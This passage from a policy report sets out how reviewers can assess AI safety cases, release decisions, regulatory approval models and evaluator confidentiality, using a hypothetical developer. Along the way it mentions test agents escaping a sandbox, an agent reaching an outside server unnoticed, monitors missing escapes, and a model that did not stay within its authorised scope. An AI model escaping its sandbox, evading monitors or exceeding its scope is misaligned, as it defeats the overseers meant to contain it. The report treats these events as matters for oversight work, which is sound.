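The top-level claim needs C, D and at least one of A and B. If a, b, c and d are the reviewers' rough estimates of the chance that each claim is true, and the claims are independent, the chance that the top-level claim holds is:

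c × d × (1 − (1 − a)(1 − b))

The estimates in the table put this chance at 86%. The weight of a claim is how many percentage points the chance would fall if the claim went from certainly true to certainly false. Multiplying the weight by the probability that the claim is false gives the expected drop in percentage points, and dividing that by the hours needed to test the claim shows where testing time is best spent.

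| Claim | Chance it is true | Weight | Expected cost | Hours to test | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sandbox | 80% | 13 points | 2.6 points | 30 | 0.09 |
| B: monitor | 85% | 18 points | 2.6 points | 20 | 0.13 |
| C: malicious software | 90% | 95 points | 9.5 points | 40 | 0.24 |
| D: correct version | 98% | 87 points | 1.7 points | 3 | 0.58 |

The reviewers should first check the claim about the version. It is very likely to be correct, but almost everything else depends on it and checking it takes only three hours. They should check the claim about malicious software next, although they are more confident in it than in the claims about the sandbox or the monitor.

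The low weights for the sandbox and the monitor depend on the assumption that the two fail independently, which the February event casts doubt on. If the monitor fails in half the cases where the sandbox fails, the chance that both claims are false rises from 3% to 10%. The expected loss from both barriers failing is then about 9 points, roughly the same as for malicious software. The reviewers should therefore test the barriers together, by giving the monitor examples of agents that have already got past the sandbox.

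These estimates are guesses, like the ones that made confirmation theory unhelpful for DeepMind's case. The reviewers can use them to decide the order of work but should not publish 86% as the chance that Larkfield's model is safe. If they disagree about the numbers, they can mark each claim high, medium or low instead, which will usually produce much the same order.

A real safety case will have many smaller claims beneath these four. When the reviewers draw some of the smaller claims at random, they could make a claim with twice the weight twice as likely to be picked.

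If an important claim fails early, the reviewers should return the case to Larkfield and stop testing the claims that depend on it. Otherwise, they should list in their findings which claims they tested, which they did not, and which untested claims could overturn the conclusion.

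## Reviewing the decision to sign off

A reviewer who finds Larkfield's safety case sound still has to judge the decision to release the model. The leaders might have approved the case without reading it, in which case they were lucky and could just as easily approve a bad one next time. Leaders can also be right to refuse a release because the safety case is weak, even if the model is in fact harmless.

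The reviewer should judge the decision by what the leaders knew, or could easily have found out, on the day they made it. This is difficult for a reviewer who knows what happened afterwards, because harm tends to look foreseeable once it has occurred. One precaution is to have the decision record graded by someone who doesn't yet know how the release turned out.

### What to check in the decision record

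| Question | Records to compare | Signs of a poor decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who had authority? | The company's framework in force that day, any delegation, the signatures | Someone signed for an absent colleague; the person with the final say was also responsible for sales |
| What had they read? | Document versions, access logs, meeting papers | They saw only slides, or an earlier version of the safety case |
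| Which objections did people raise, and who answered them? | The dissent report, the replies, successive drafts | An objection disappears between drafts without an answer |
| Which conditions did they set? | The sign-off, later monitoring records | "Subject to further monitoring", with no owner, date or consequence |
| What residual risk did they accept? | The estimate they saw, the limit in the framework | The record says only that the risk is "acceptable" |
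| Did commercial deadlines shape the timing? | Launch plans, customer contracts, the test schedule | The testing shrank while the launch date stayed the same |

Suppose Larkfield's sales team had promised customers a launch on Monday 20 July. The dissent report arrived on Thursday evening, the safety team replied at noon on Friday, and the panel approved the release three hours later. According to access logs, two of the three panel members opened only the summary. Staff had planned to run 8,000 test tasks but stopped at 5,000.

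None of this proves that the launch date drove the decision. Another 3,000 tasks without an escape would have lowered the upper limit on the escape rate only from about 0.06% to 0.04%, so stopping early may have been reasonable. But somebody should have written down that reasoning at the time. Three hours is also little time to weigh new objections, unless the panel had been following the work for weeks.

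Access logs can't show whether the people who opened a document understood it. To check, the reviewer can ask each signatory separately to explain the main argument and name the objection that worried them most. If none of them can name an objection, their signatures are weak evidence that they understood the document.

Residual risk is easy to leave vague. Larkfield's tests were consistent with as many as 6,000 escapes in six months, of which the monitor might miss 300. The leaders could not have meaningfully accepted that risk without seeing these figures. If they did accept it, the record should give the figures and explain why the likely harm was tolerable.

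Commercial pressure is easier to detect across several decisions than in one. Suppose all 12 of Larkfield's major sign-offs last year went ahead on the planned date. A panel that delayed or refused one case in five would approve 12 in a row without delay only about 7% of the time. But the safety team might be withdrawing weak cases before they reach the panel, so the reviewer should also ask for any withdrawn drafts.

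### Four ways of dividing the decision

Larkfield's leaders decided alone. Other industries divide such decisions between the company and a regulator.

| System | Who decides | Larkfield's release under similar rules |
|---|---|---|
| UK offshore oil and gas | The regulator accepts or rejects the safety case | Larkfield submits its case months ahead and waits |
| UK nuclear sites | The regulator gives permission at set stages | Larkfield needs permission to start training, again for internal use and again for release |
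| US nuclear plants, for changes | The operator, unless the change meets certain criteria | Larkfield releases an updated model if its own staff find that no criterion applies |
| US aircraft certification | The regulator, relying heavily on authorised company employees | The authority signs, but Larkfield's employees have done most of the checking |

#### Offshore platforms

In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Government inspectors had visited the month before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that their inspections were too superficial to test how the operator managed safety. The inspectors worked for the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production. Cullen recommended moving oversight of offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, and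 requiring operators to submit safety cases.

Under the present rules, the process for a new production platform runs roughly as follows:

1. The operator sends its safety case to the regulator, normally at least six months before the platform starts operating.
2. Specialists in fields such as fire, structures and human factors examine it and put questions to the operator.
3. The regulator accepts or rejects the case. The platform may not operate without acceptance.
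4. The operator has to follow the accepted case, get acceptance for any material change and review the whole case at least every five years. Inspectors visit to check that the platform matches the document.

Acceptance means the regulator believes the operator's approach could control the major dangers if the operator follows its written plan. It does not certify that the platform is safe, and the operator remains responsible. As a result, the regulator needs less expertise, because its specialists have to find faults in a design but don't have to create the design themselves.

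Moving the inspectors out of the Department of Energy addressed one source of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The six-month delay would be harder to transfer to AI. It is short for a platform that operates for decades, but frontier developers release a major model about every 110 days, according to a 2024 estimate cited in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025).

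#### UK nuclear sites

Nuclear operators in Britain hold a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Its conditions let the ONR stop work at chosen points, such as the start of construction, commissioning, or restart after a periodic shutdown. Before each "hold point", the operator writes a safety case for the next stage. The operator's own independent assessors check the case, and a nuclear safety committee that includes outsiders advises on it. ONR specialists then examine a sample of the case, concentrating on what is new or most dangerous, and give or withhold permission.

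One licence condition that would be particularly useful for AI requires an operator to tell the ONR, and give its reasons, if it intends to reject its safety committee's advice. The regulator therefore learns about overruled objections without having to search for them.

The Hunterston B power station in Scotland shows both the strength and the drawback of the system. In March 2018 the operator, EDF, shut down one of its reactors for inspection and found more cracks in the graphite core than the existing safety case allowed. EDF wrote a new case, and in August 2020 the ONR let the reactor run for about six more months. The reactor had been idle for 29 months, though EDF spent part of that time on inspections and analysis.

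The ONR could challenge EDF because it had access to graphite specialists. An AI authority without comparable specialists would have to trust the developer or refuse permission out of caution. Regulatory capture is also a risk, since Britain has few nuclear operators and the same people deal with one another for years. The ONR publishes reports explaining its major permissions, which at least lets outsiders examine its reasons.

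#### Changes at US nuclear plants

An American nuclear operator makes far too many changes for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to approve each one. Under a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, the operator's engineers first screen a proposed change to see whether it affects the plant as its safety analysis report describes it. If it does, they answer eight questions in writing. Among other things, they ask whether the change would:

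- make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent;
- create the possibility of a different type of accident;
- depart from a method of calculation that the report relies on.

A single "yes" means the operator needs the NRC to approve a licence amendment. Any change to the plant's technical specifications, which are its binding operating limits, also needs an amendment. Otherwise the operator may go ahead. It keeps the written evaluations and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years. Inspectors review a sample, including some changes that the engineers screened out at the start.

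The rule uses the operator's knowledge of its own plant and causes almost no delay for minor changes. Its weakness is that the people who want a change decide whether anyone else should examine it. At the San Onofre plant in California, the operator replaced the steam generators and concluded that the replacement as a whole needed no license amendment, although the NRC approved some related changes to the technical specifications. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, inspections found unexpected wear in many other tubes, and the plant never restarted.

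The NRC's inspector general reported in 2014 that inspectors had reviewed the operator's evaluation in 2009 and missed opportunities to find its shortcomings. A full approval process might also have missed the fault, because it lay in the manufacturer's computer modelling. The case is therefore stronger evidence against relying on a brief inspection than for requiring prior approval.

An AI version of the rule would also have to account for small changes adding up. If Larkfield made 20 changes and each raised the chance of an escape by 5%, each might count as minimal, but together they would raise the chance to about 2.7 times its original level. Larkfield should therefore compare each new version with the last one that an outsider examined, not with the one just before it.

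#### Boeing's 737 MAX

A new airliner formally needs prior approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to certify it before it can carry passengers. But the FAA lacks the staff to check everything. It agrees with the manufacturer on which rules apply and how to show compliance, then decides which findings to make itself and which to delegate. At Boeing, employees authorised to act for the FAA make the delegated findings, while Boeing still pays and manages them. The FAA oversees their work and issues the certificate.

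The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. During development Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees at a time, and key FAA engineers did not know about the change. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

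About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees doing delegated certification work. A congressional investigation found a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported potential "undue pressure". Delegation supplied expertise and avoided delay, but it made the FAA depend on people whose employer wanted the aircraft certified quickly. In 2020 Congress limited the FAA's ability to delegate findings about new safety-critical features before examining them itself.

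*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine auditing systems and classes aviation safety among those in which public bodies are highly involved. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a regulator can be heavily involved on paper without closely examining the feature that matters. When an authority approves an AI model, a reviewer should therefore ask which conclusions the authority's staff tested themselves and which they took from the developer.

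### How AI developers sign off

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, its leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The group may recommend approving a release, or it may ask for more tests or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the framework, a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that could open unprecedented routes also needs them during development.

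A reviewer would learn the most from a record of the leadership rejecting the group's advice. Any one of three senior leaders can veto a training run, but the framework lets the leadership overrule its safety advisers on releases. OpenAI could copy the British nuclear condition by telling an outside body whenever the leadership overrules them.

Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group, notes that to win permission for its corporate restructuring, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only the company's mission when making safety and security decisions. A reviewer could therefore treat a board paper that weighed lost revenue against a safety risk as evidence of a breach. But the obligation falls on the directors, and under the framework, the company's leadership makes the initial decision.

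Anthropic's 2025 policy left the main decisions to its chief executive and a named Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework assigned them to the "appropriate" corporate governance body, which makes it harder for an outsider to check whether the right people signed off. Companies revise these documents often, so the reviewer needs the version in force when the decision was made.

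Internal audit could test whether the procedure works before an outside review. Internal auditors are employees or contractors who report directly to the board, not to the managers they examine. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, the systems around them, and governance, which includes release gates, escalation and the power to override. They expect governance audits to be the cheapest and to stay valid longest, because lines of authority change less often than models.

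A governance audit can establish that Larkfield's panel had a veto and received the dissent report, but not that the panel was right about the sandbox. Gomez and colleagues therefore also consider combining all three levels, at greater cost. An annual audit could also come too late, after three major releases. As of December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks of developers extended to company-wide governance. The EU's Code of Practice, however, requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages systemic risk properly.

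### A refusal and a delay

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The reviewer should examine a refusal as closely as an approval. They would want to know who made it, which results they relied on, and what would have to change before they reconsidered. The reviewer should also look up how the last model OpenAI released performed on the same tests. If it did almost as badly, either the earlier approval or the later refusal needs explaining. The record should also show whether staff may keep using the model, since withholding it from the public does not by itself end internal use.

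The refusal is some evidence that OpenAI's process can stop a product, but it came in an unusual month. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI had already paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety work, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A single refusal under intense public scrutiny doesn't show whether the same results would have stopped a release in a year with less scrutiny.

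Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment, and will wait longer if the improvements are insufficient by then, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A reviewer in January would want to see the criteria for sufficient improvement that Anthropic had written down in November. Without them, the company could declare the improvements sufficient whenever it was ready to train.

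### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would leave the sign-off with developers but create a way to stop a model in an emergency. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the steps:

1. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, periodically assess each developer and its frontier models.
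2. An evaluator who finds an "imminent enumerated risk" reports it to Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
3. Commerce may ask a federal court in Washington to halt the model.
4. A judge decides whether to suspend it.

The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and meet California's threshold of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents leading developers had recently disclosed caused harm on that scale. The test, however, concerns future harm.

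The emergency procedure covers imminent catastrophes, not whether the developer decided well. An evaluator might find that Larkfield's leaders never read the safety case and that its main argument fails, but if no catastrophe were imminent, there would be no 72-hour alert and no grounds for a court order.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves, with no licensing or standards, while the FRONTIER Act provides for both. Under the draft, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, points out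 that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the use of a court. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but accepts that the bar can't be so high that nobody uses the power. Mowshowitz replies that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI accidents may be irreversible.

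Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse. In June 2026, US export controls forced it to suspend access to two of its models for nearly three weeks. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls, it reserved the right to reimpose them but did not define the criteria or guarantee any process, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. A court hearing would protect a developer better, but a judge deciding without deference might have to resolve a technical dispute within days, with less expertise than either side. Commerce also promotes American business, so making it the only agency that could act would recreate part of the conflict Cullen found at the Department of Energy.

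Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the draft's provisions on overriding state laws. On 30 November its chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlining legislation that would require developers to assess risks before training or internal use as well as before release. Mynavi News reports that authorities could block any of these steps if the risk to society was unacceptable. A developer would also have to wait some 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the authority could extend the wait. This is closer to notice with a power to object than to prior approval.

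Congress has passed none of this. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act are rewriting it so that it would not override stronger state laws. A new Congress takes over in January 2027.

### Prior approval or later inspection

The main argument for prior approval is that some harm cannot be reversed. If Larkfield published its model's weights and they proved dangerous, an inspector who found the problem six months later could not get them back. Requiring approval also gives the authority leverage, because a developer that wants to proceed has to answer its questions. If the rule covers every developer, the careful ones lose less by waiting. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* reports that OpenAI makes a similar argument for shared safety standards.

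Opponents can reply that an authority may approve something it does not understand. The FAA's certification of the 737 MAX gave passengers false assurance, and an understaffed AI authority might likewise give official approval to Larkfield's own conclusions. Political interference is another danger. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the administration's actions in 2026 already amount to licensing, despite a June executive order that disclaimed that aim.

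Supporters of later inspection make a good point that inspectors can see how customers use a model, which no test before release fully reproduces. METR relied partly on the record of public use when it judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Later inspection also lets a small staff cover many decisions, and no developer can defend a bad release by pointing to an official approval. The best reply is that the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates. San Onofre's inspectors had the operator's evaluation years before the leak, and their review did not prevent it.

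A rough calculation shows where the two sides really differ. Approval is worth its cost if:

chance that a release would cause serious harm × chance that the authority would stop it × size of the harm > cost of delay and mistaken refusals

Suppose one release in 500 would cause $10 billion of harm, and the authority would stop half of those releases. Requiring approval would then prevent an expected $10 million of harm per release, which might be less than the cost of a month's delay. If the harm were $1 trillion, approval would prevent an expected $1 billion per release. People who fear catastrophe can therefore favour prior approval even from a mediocre authority, while people who expect ordinary product failures can reasonably oppose it.

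The authority can review some decisions more closely than others. If six developers each made 12 major sign-offs a year, and each review took four person-months, as the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case did, the authority would need 24 full-time specialists. That is feasible, though the figure excludes management, enforcement and the tests themselves. Stein and colleagues estimate that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the US or EU might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. Time may be a tighter limit than staffing, because the DeepMind review took three months and developers release major models almost that often.

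A sensible rule would require permission for the few steps that could cause irreversible harm, such as starting a much larger training run or publishing weights, and leave the rest to later inspection. The authority would have to write the criteria that separate the two groups, as the NRC did with its eight questions, because developers would have an incentive to call a major step minor. Inspectors should include in their sample some of the changes that Larkfield decided were too small to need permission.

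## What reviewers may see, and what they may publish

The reviewer now knows things about Larkfield that the public does not, including that an agent reached an outside server in February without anyone noticing. Confidentiality law and the reviewer's contract with Larkfield determine how much the company had to show and how much the reviewer may pass on.

### Four reasons for secrecy

Larkfield can have good reasons to keep part of a file secret, but each reason covers only certain information and usually justifies withholding it only from certain people.

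| Reason | What it can justify withholding | From whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Model architecture, training methods, weights | Competitors and the public | While the information gives Larkfield an advantage |
| Security | Unrepaired flaws, passwords, ways past a monitor | Anyone who does not need the detail to protect a system | Until the repair; indefinitely for help with weapons |
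| Personal data | Names, messages, customer records | Anyone who can do their work without it, often including the reviewer | As long as the data could identify someone |
| Candour | Interview notes, self-critical opinions, legal advice | Courts and the public; sometimes the regulator | Permanently for interviews; until the investigation ends for its conclusions |

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Trade secrecy is a good reason to keep Larkfield's training methods from rivals, but a weak reason to keep them from an official with a legal duty of secrecy. A fact that is merely embarrassing is not a trade secret. If the monitor missed 12 of 40 test escapes, for example, a rival would learn almost nothing from that figure about how to build a better model.

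Other cases are harder. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites a person who knew of past dealings with AI companies, who said that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reviewer needs to judge risk. For example, the rewards Larkfield used in training might explain why its agents get around restrictions, but they might also be worth copying.

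Security more often justifies delaying publication than withholding details permanently. If Larkfield described the misconfigured mirror before repairing it, attackers could use the description to exploit the fault. After the repair, Larkfield would have little reason to hide the fault, but details of how a monitor works may need longer protection because future models could learn them from published text.

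Reviewers can usually work from masked copies, in which codes replace people's names. Deciding how long to keep the originals is harder. The federal agencies' guidance tells developers to preserve logs and reasoning traces, and National Law Review advises companies to reconcile this with their privacy duties before an incident. Larkfield could keep one sealed original, with a deletion date, and let investigators use the masked copy.

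Candour is a concern because an honest report can be used against the company that wrote it. The report may show what engineers knew and when, and Hoefer points out that this is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. This is a reason to protect what the duty engineer says in an interview, but not the network logs, which Larkfield's computers recorded whether or not anyone was candid.

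### The confidentiality rules in force

California can withhold from the public nearly everything that developers send it. SB 53, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk from the state's public records law. Only staff with a specific need may see reports about internal use. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security.

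The public gets the Office's annual summary, which must be anonymous and aggregated, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. There are so few frontier developers that even an anonymous account of a distinctive incident might identify the company. The Office may therefore have to choose between revealing the company and publishing a summary too vague to be useful.

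The EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the Act to keep information confidential. They must protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. This duty does not stop authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings. Companies that signed the Code of Practice publish summaries of their model reports when this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, but they may leave out sensitive commercial information.

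#### Legal privilege

Legal privilege lets a client refuse to hand over confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice. American courts also give some protection to documents a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts. Larkfield could withhold its lawyers' memo on whether SB 53 required a report about the March incident, but it could not make the network logs privileged by sending them to a lawyer.

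That memo may be the best evidence of why Larkfield did not report. A reviewer should therefore ask the company to record its reporting decision separately, including the facts it considered and its reasons, and to leave the legal advice in the memo.

Some companies run entire investigations through their lawyers. The federal agencies' guidance does not address privilege, and National Law Review recommends putting investigations and after-action reports under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. A lawyer's involvement does not always keep a report confidential. After a 2019 data breach, Capital One's outside lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons anyway.

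A company can also lose privilege over a document by sharing it. In most American courts, a company that voluntarily shows a privileged document to a regulator can no longer withhold it from private claimants. Congress made an exception for banks, which may give privileged documents to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else. No similar statute covers an AI developer that shows its files to an outside evaluator, so developers have a reason to hold back privileged material even from reviewers they trust.

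#### The cybersecurity information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets American companies exchange technical signs of an attack, and ways to defend against it, with one another and with the government. Information they give the government stays out of public records, and sharing it does not waive privilege. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. CNA notes that the act also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules.

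The law is due to expire on 11 December 2026. It has lapsed twice, first in September 2025, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it to 2035, but the Senate had not begun floor debate on its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Information that companies share before the law lapses stays protected afterwards. Anyone at Larkfield who wants to share information after 11 December needs to check whether Congress has renewed the law.

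Even if Congress renews the law, it fits AI incidents poorly. It would cover the requests that Larkfield's agent sent and the flaw it exploited. It probably would not cover an explanation of why the model ignored its instructions, or a near-miss that involved no threat to a computer system.

### Criticism that stays private if the firm corrects it

The PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in individual audits but at first keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private. Under the 2002 statute, the firm has 12 months from the date of the inspection report to correct those weaknesses. It sends the board evidence of what it has done. If the board is satisfied, the criticisms stay private for good. Otherwise the board publishes them, although the firm can first ask the SEC to review that decision.

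The threat of publication gives a firm a strong reason to fix the problem, and the year's grace makes it less risky to discuss it frankly. The main objection is that companies may hire an auditor without knowing that its regulator has found a serious weakness. The public also can't check whether the board accepted a real correction or a cosmetic one. Publication can also come years late, as in October 2011, when the board released criticisms of Deloitte from a report dated May 2008.

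A year would be too long for AI because developers release new models so often. A reviewer could instead give the company 60 days to correct a weakness in its monitoring, and no grace period if customers were already exposed to the danger. The reviewer could also publish the number of criticisms at once, with the date by which Larkfield must deal with them, so outsiders would at least know that problems existed.

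### The protection of medical peer review

When a patient dies unexpectedly in an American hospital, a committee of doctors may meet to discuss what went wrong. Nearly every state protects at least some of the committee's records from use in malpractice suits. A 2005 federal law adds a privilege for analyses that hospitals send to registered patient safety organisations. The patient's medical record stays available, so a hospital can't hide a test result by discussing it in committee.

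Supporters of keeping peer review secret argue that doctors would otherwise say less about their own and their colleagues' mistakes. This is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can count the mistakes doctors would have kept to themselves. Opponents argue that families lose access to the best explanation of what happened, and that hospitals can use secrecy to protect bad doctors. In 2004, Florida voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of adverse medical incidents, including many that the state's peer-review laws had kept from them.

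Some evidence also suggests that private review leads to little outside action. Hospitals must tell a national data bank when they restrict a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days over competence or conduct. The campaign group Public Citizen reported in 2009 that nearly half of hospitals had never made such a report. Some may have had nothing to report, but that seems unlikely to be true of all of them.

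The medical model's distinction between discussion and record is useful for Larkfield. It could protect the engineer's interview while leaving the logs, the triage note and the final list of causes open to a reviewer. Without a statute, though, Larkfield could promise only that it would not punish the engineer, because a court might still order it to produce the interview notes.

### What embedded evaluators can see

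Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer's offices, often on its computers. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised them access like an employee's. Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". By early October, according to Reuters, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, for fear that trade secrets would leak. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

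Anthropic has since come closest to the original promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it shows evaluators the information and has them share evidence and conclusions.

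METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier examine a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. A reader who sees "independently evaluated" on an Anthropic report therefore needs to know which tier the evaluator was in.

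OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Two of them have published enough of their terms to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | No end date announced | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Similar to internal risk teams, with three exclusions | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts, safety case documents |
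| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI approves; others after OpenAI is told | Researchers whom OpenAI approves |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Staff statements need confirmation | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

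Transluce, a non-profit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo's terms let OpenAI withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. METR has an agreement with OpenAI to examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope would be narrower than METR had proposed.

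Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages, in an NPR story carried by Head Topics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. This limits their ability to judge decisions, because messages between teams would be the obvious place to learn why the warning signs before the Hugging Face breach were not passed on. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that assessors may ask to speak to more staff.

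Formal access is of limited use if staff are afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, colleagues may be cautious about speaking to evaluators. Private interviews, which METR has proposed, would help only if staff trusted the company not to look for the source.

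Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident inspectors regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison fits METR's access but overstates its power. Bank examiners keep most of their findings secret, but their agencies can order a bank to change. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so its influence depends largely on what it can publish. Secrecy also kept depositors from learning about problems at Silicon Valley Bank. After the bank failed in March 2023, a Federal Reserve review revealed that it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings.

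### Comments, redactions and approval

A developer may have the right to comment on a draft, to redact parts of it, or to approve the report before publication. Comments are useful because reviewers make mistakes, and a reviewer can reject a comment that is wrong. A redaction removes information but can leave the conclusion intact. A right of approval lets the developer suppress an unfavourable report. A confidentiality agreement can have the same effect. A contract seen by Reuters bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, so if everything they learn is confidential, the company controls what they can publish.

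Redactions work best when someone independent has read the redacted text. METR (2026) checked five redactions in Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. It thought all five were justified because disclosure would have harmed Anthropic and done little to help the public understand the risk. But it found that one passage labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive, and that the label on another should have included operational security. METR's review gave readers better grounds than Anthropic's word for believing that nothing important was missing.

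OpenAI's agreement with Apollo does not allow redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable, but another term, quoted by thezvi, could have a similar effect. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, and Apollo can't verify this because the logs for those days are missing. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it may also keep out some true accounts.

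Transluce's terms let it test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish those results, even though many of the incidents of 2026 involved such models. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publish which requests for access OpenAI granted or refused, and other evaluators could easily do the same.

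The report on the Hugging Face breach shows that a developer can influence a review even without a veto over it. METR and Redwood's visit grew from two days to six over three trips, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after they pointed out gaps. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. They say that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, but they acknowledge that their wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents affected their judgement about what to write and redact. A reviewer with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

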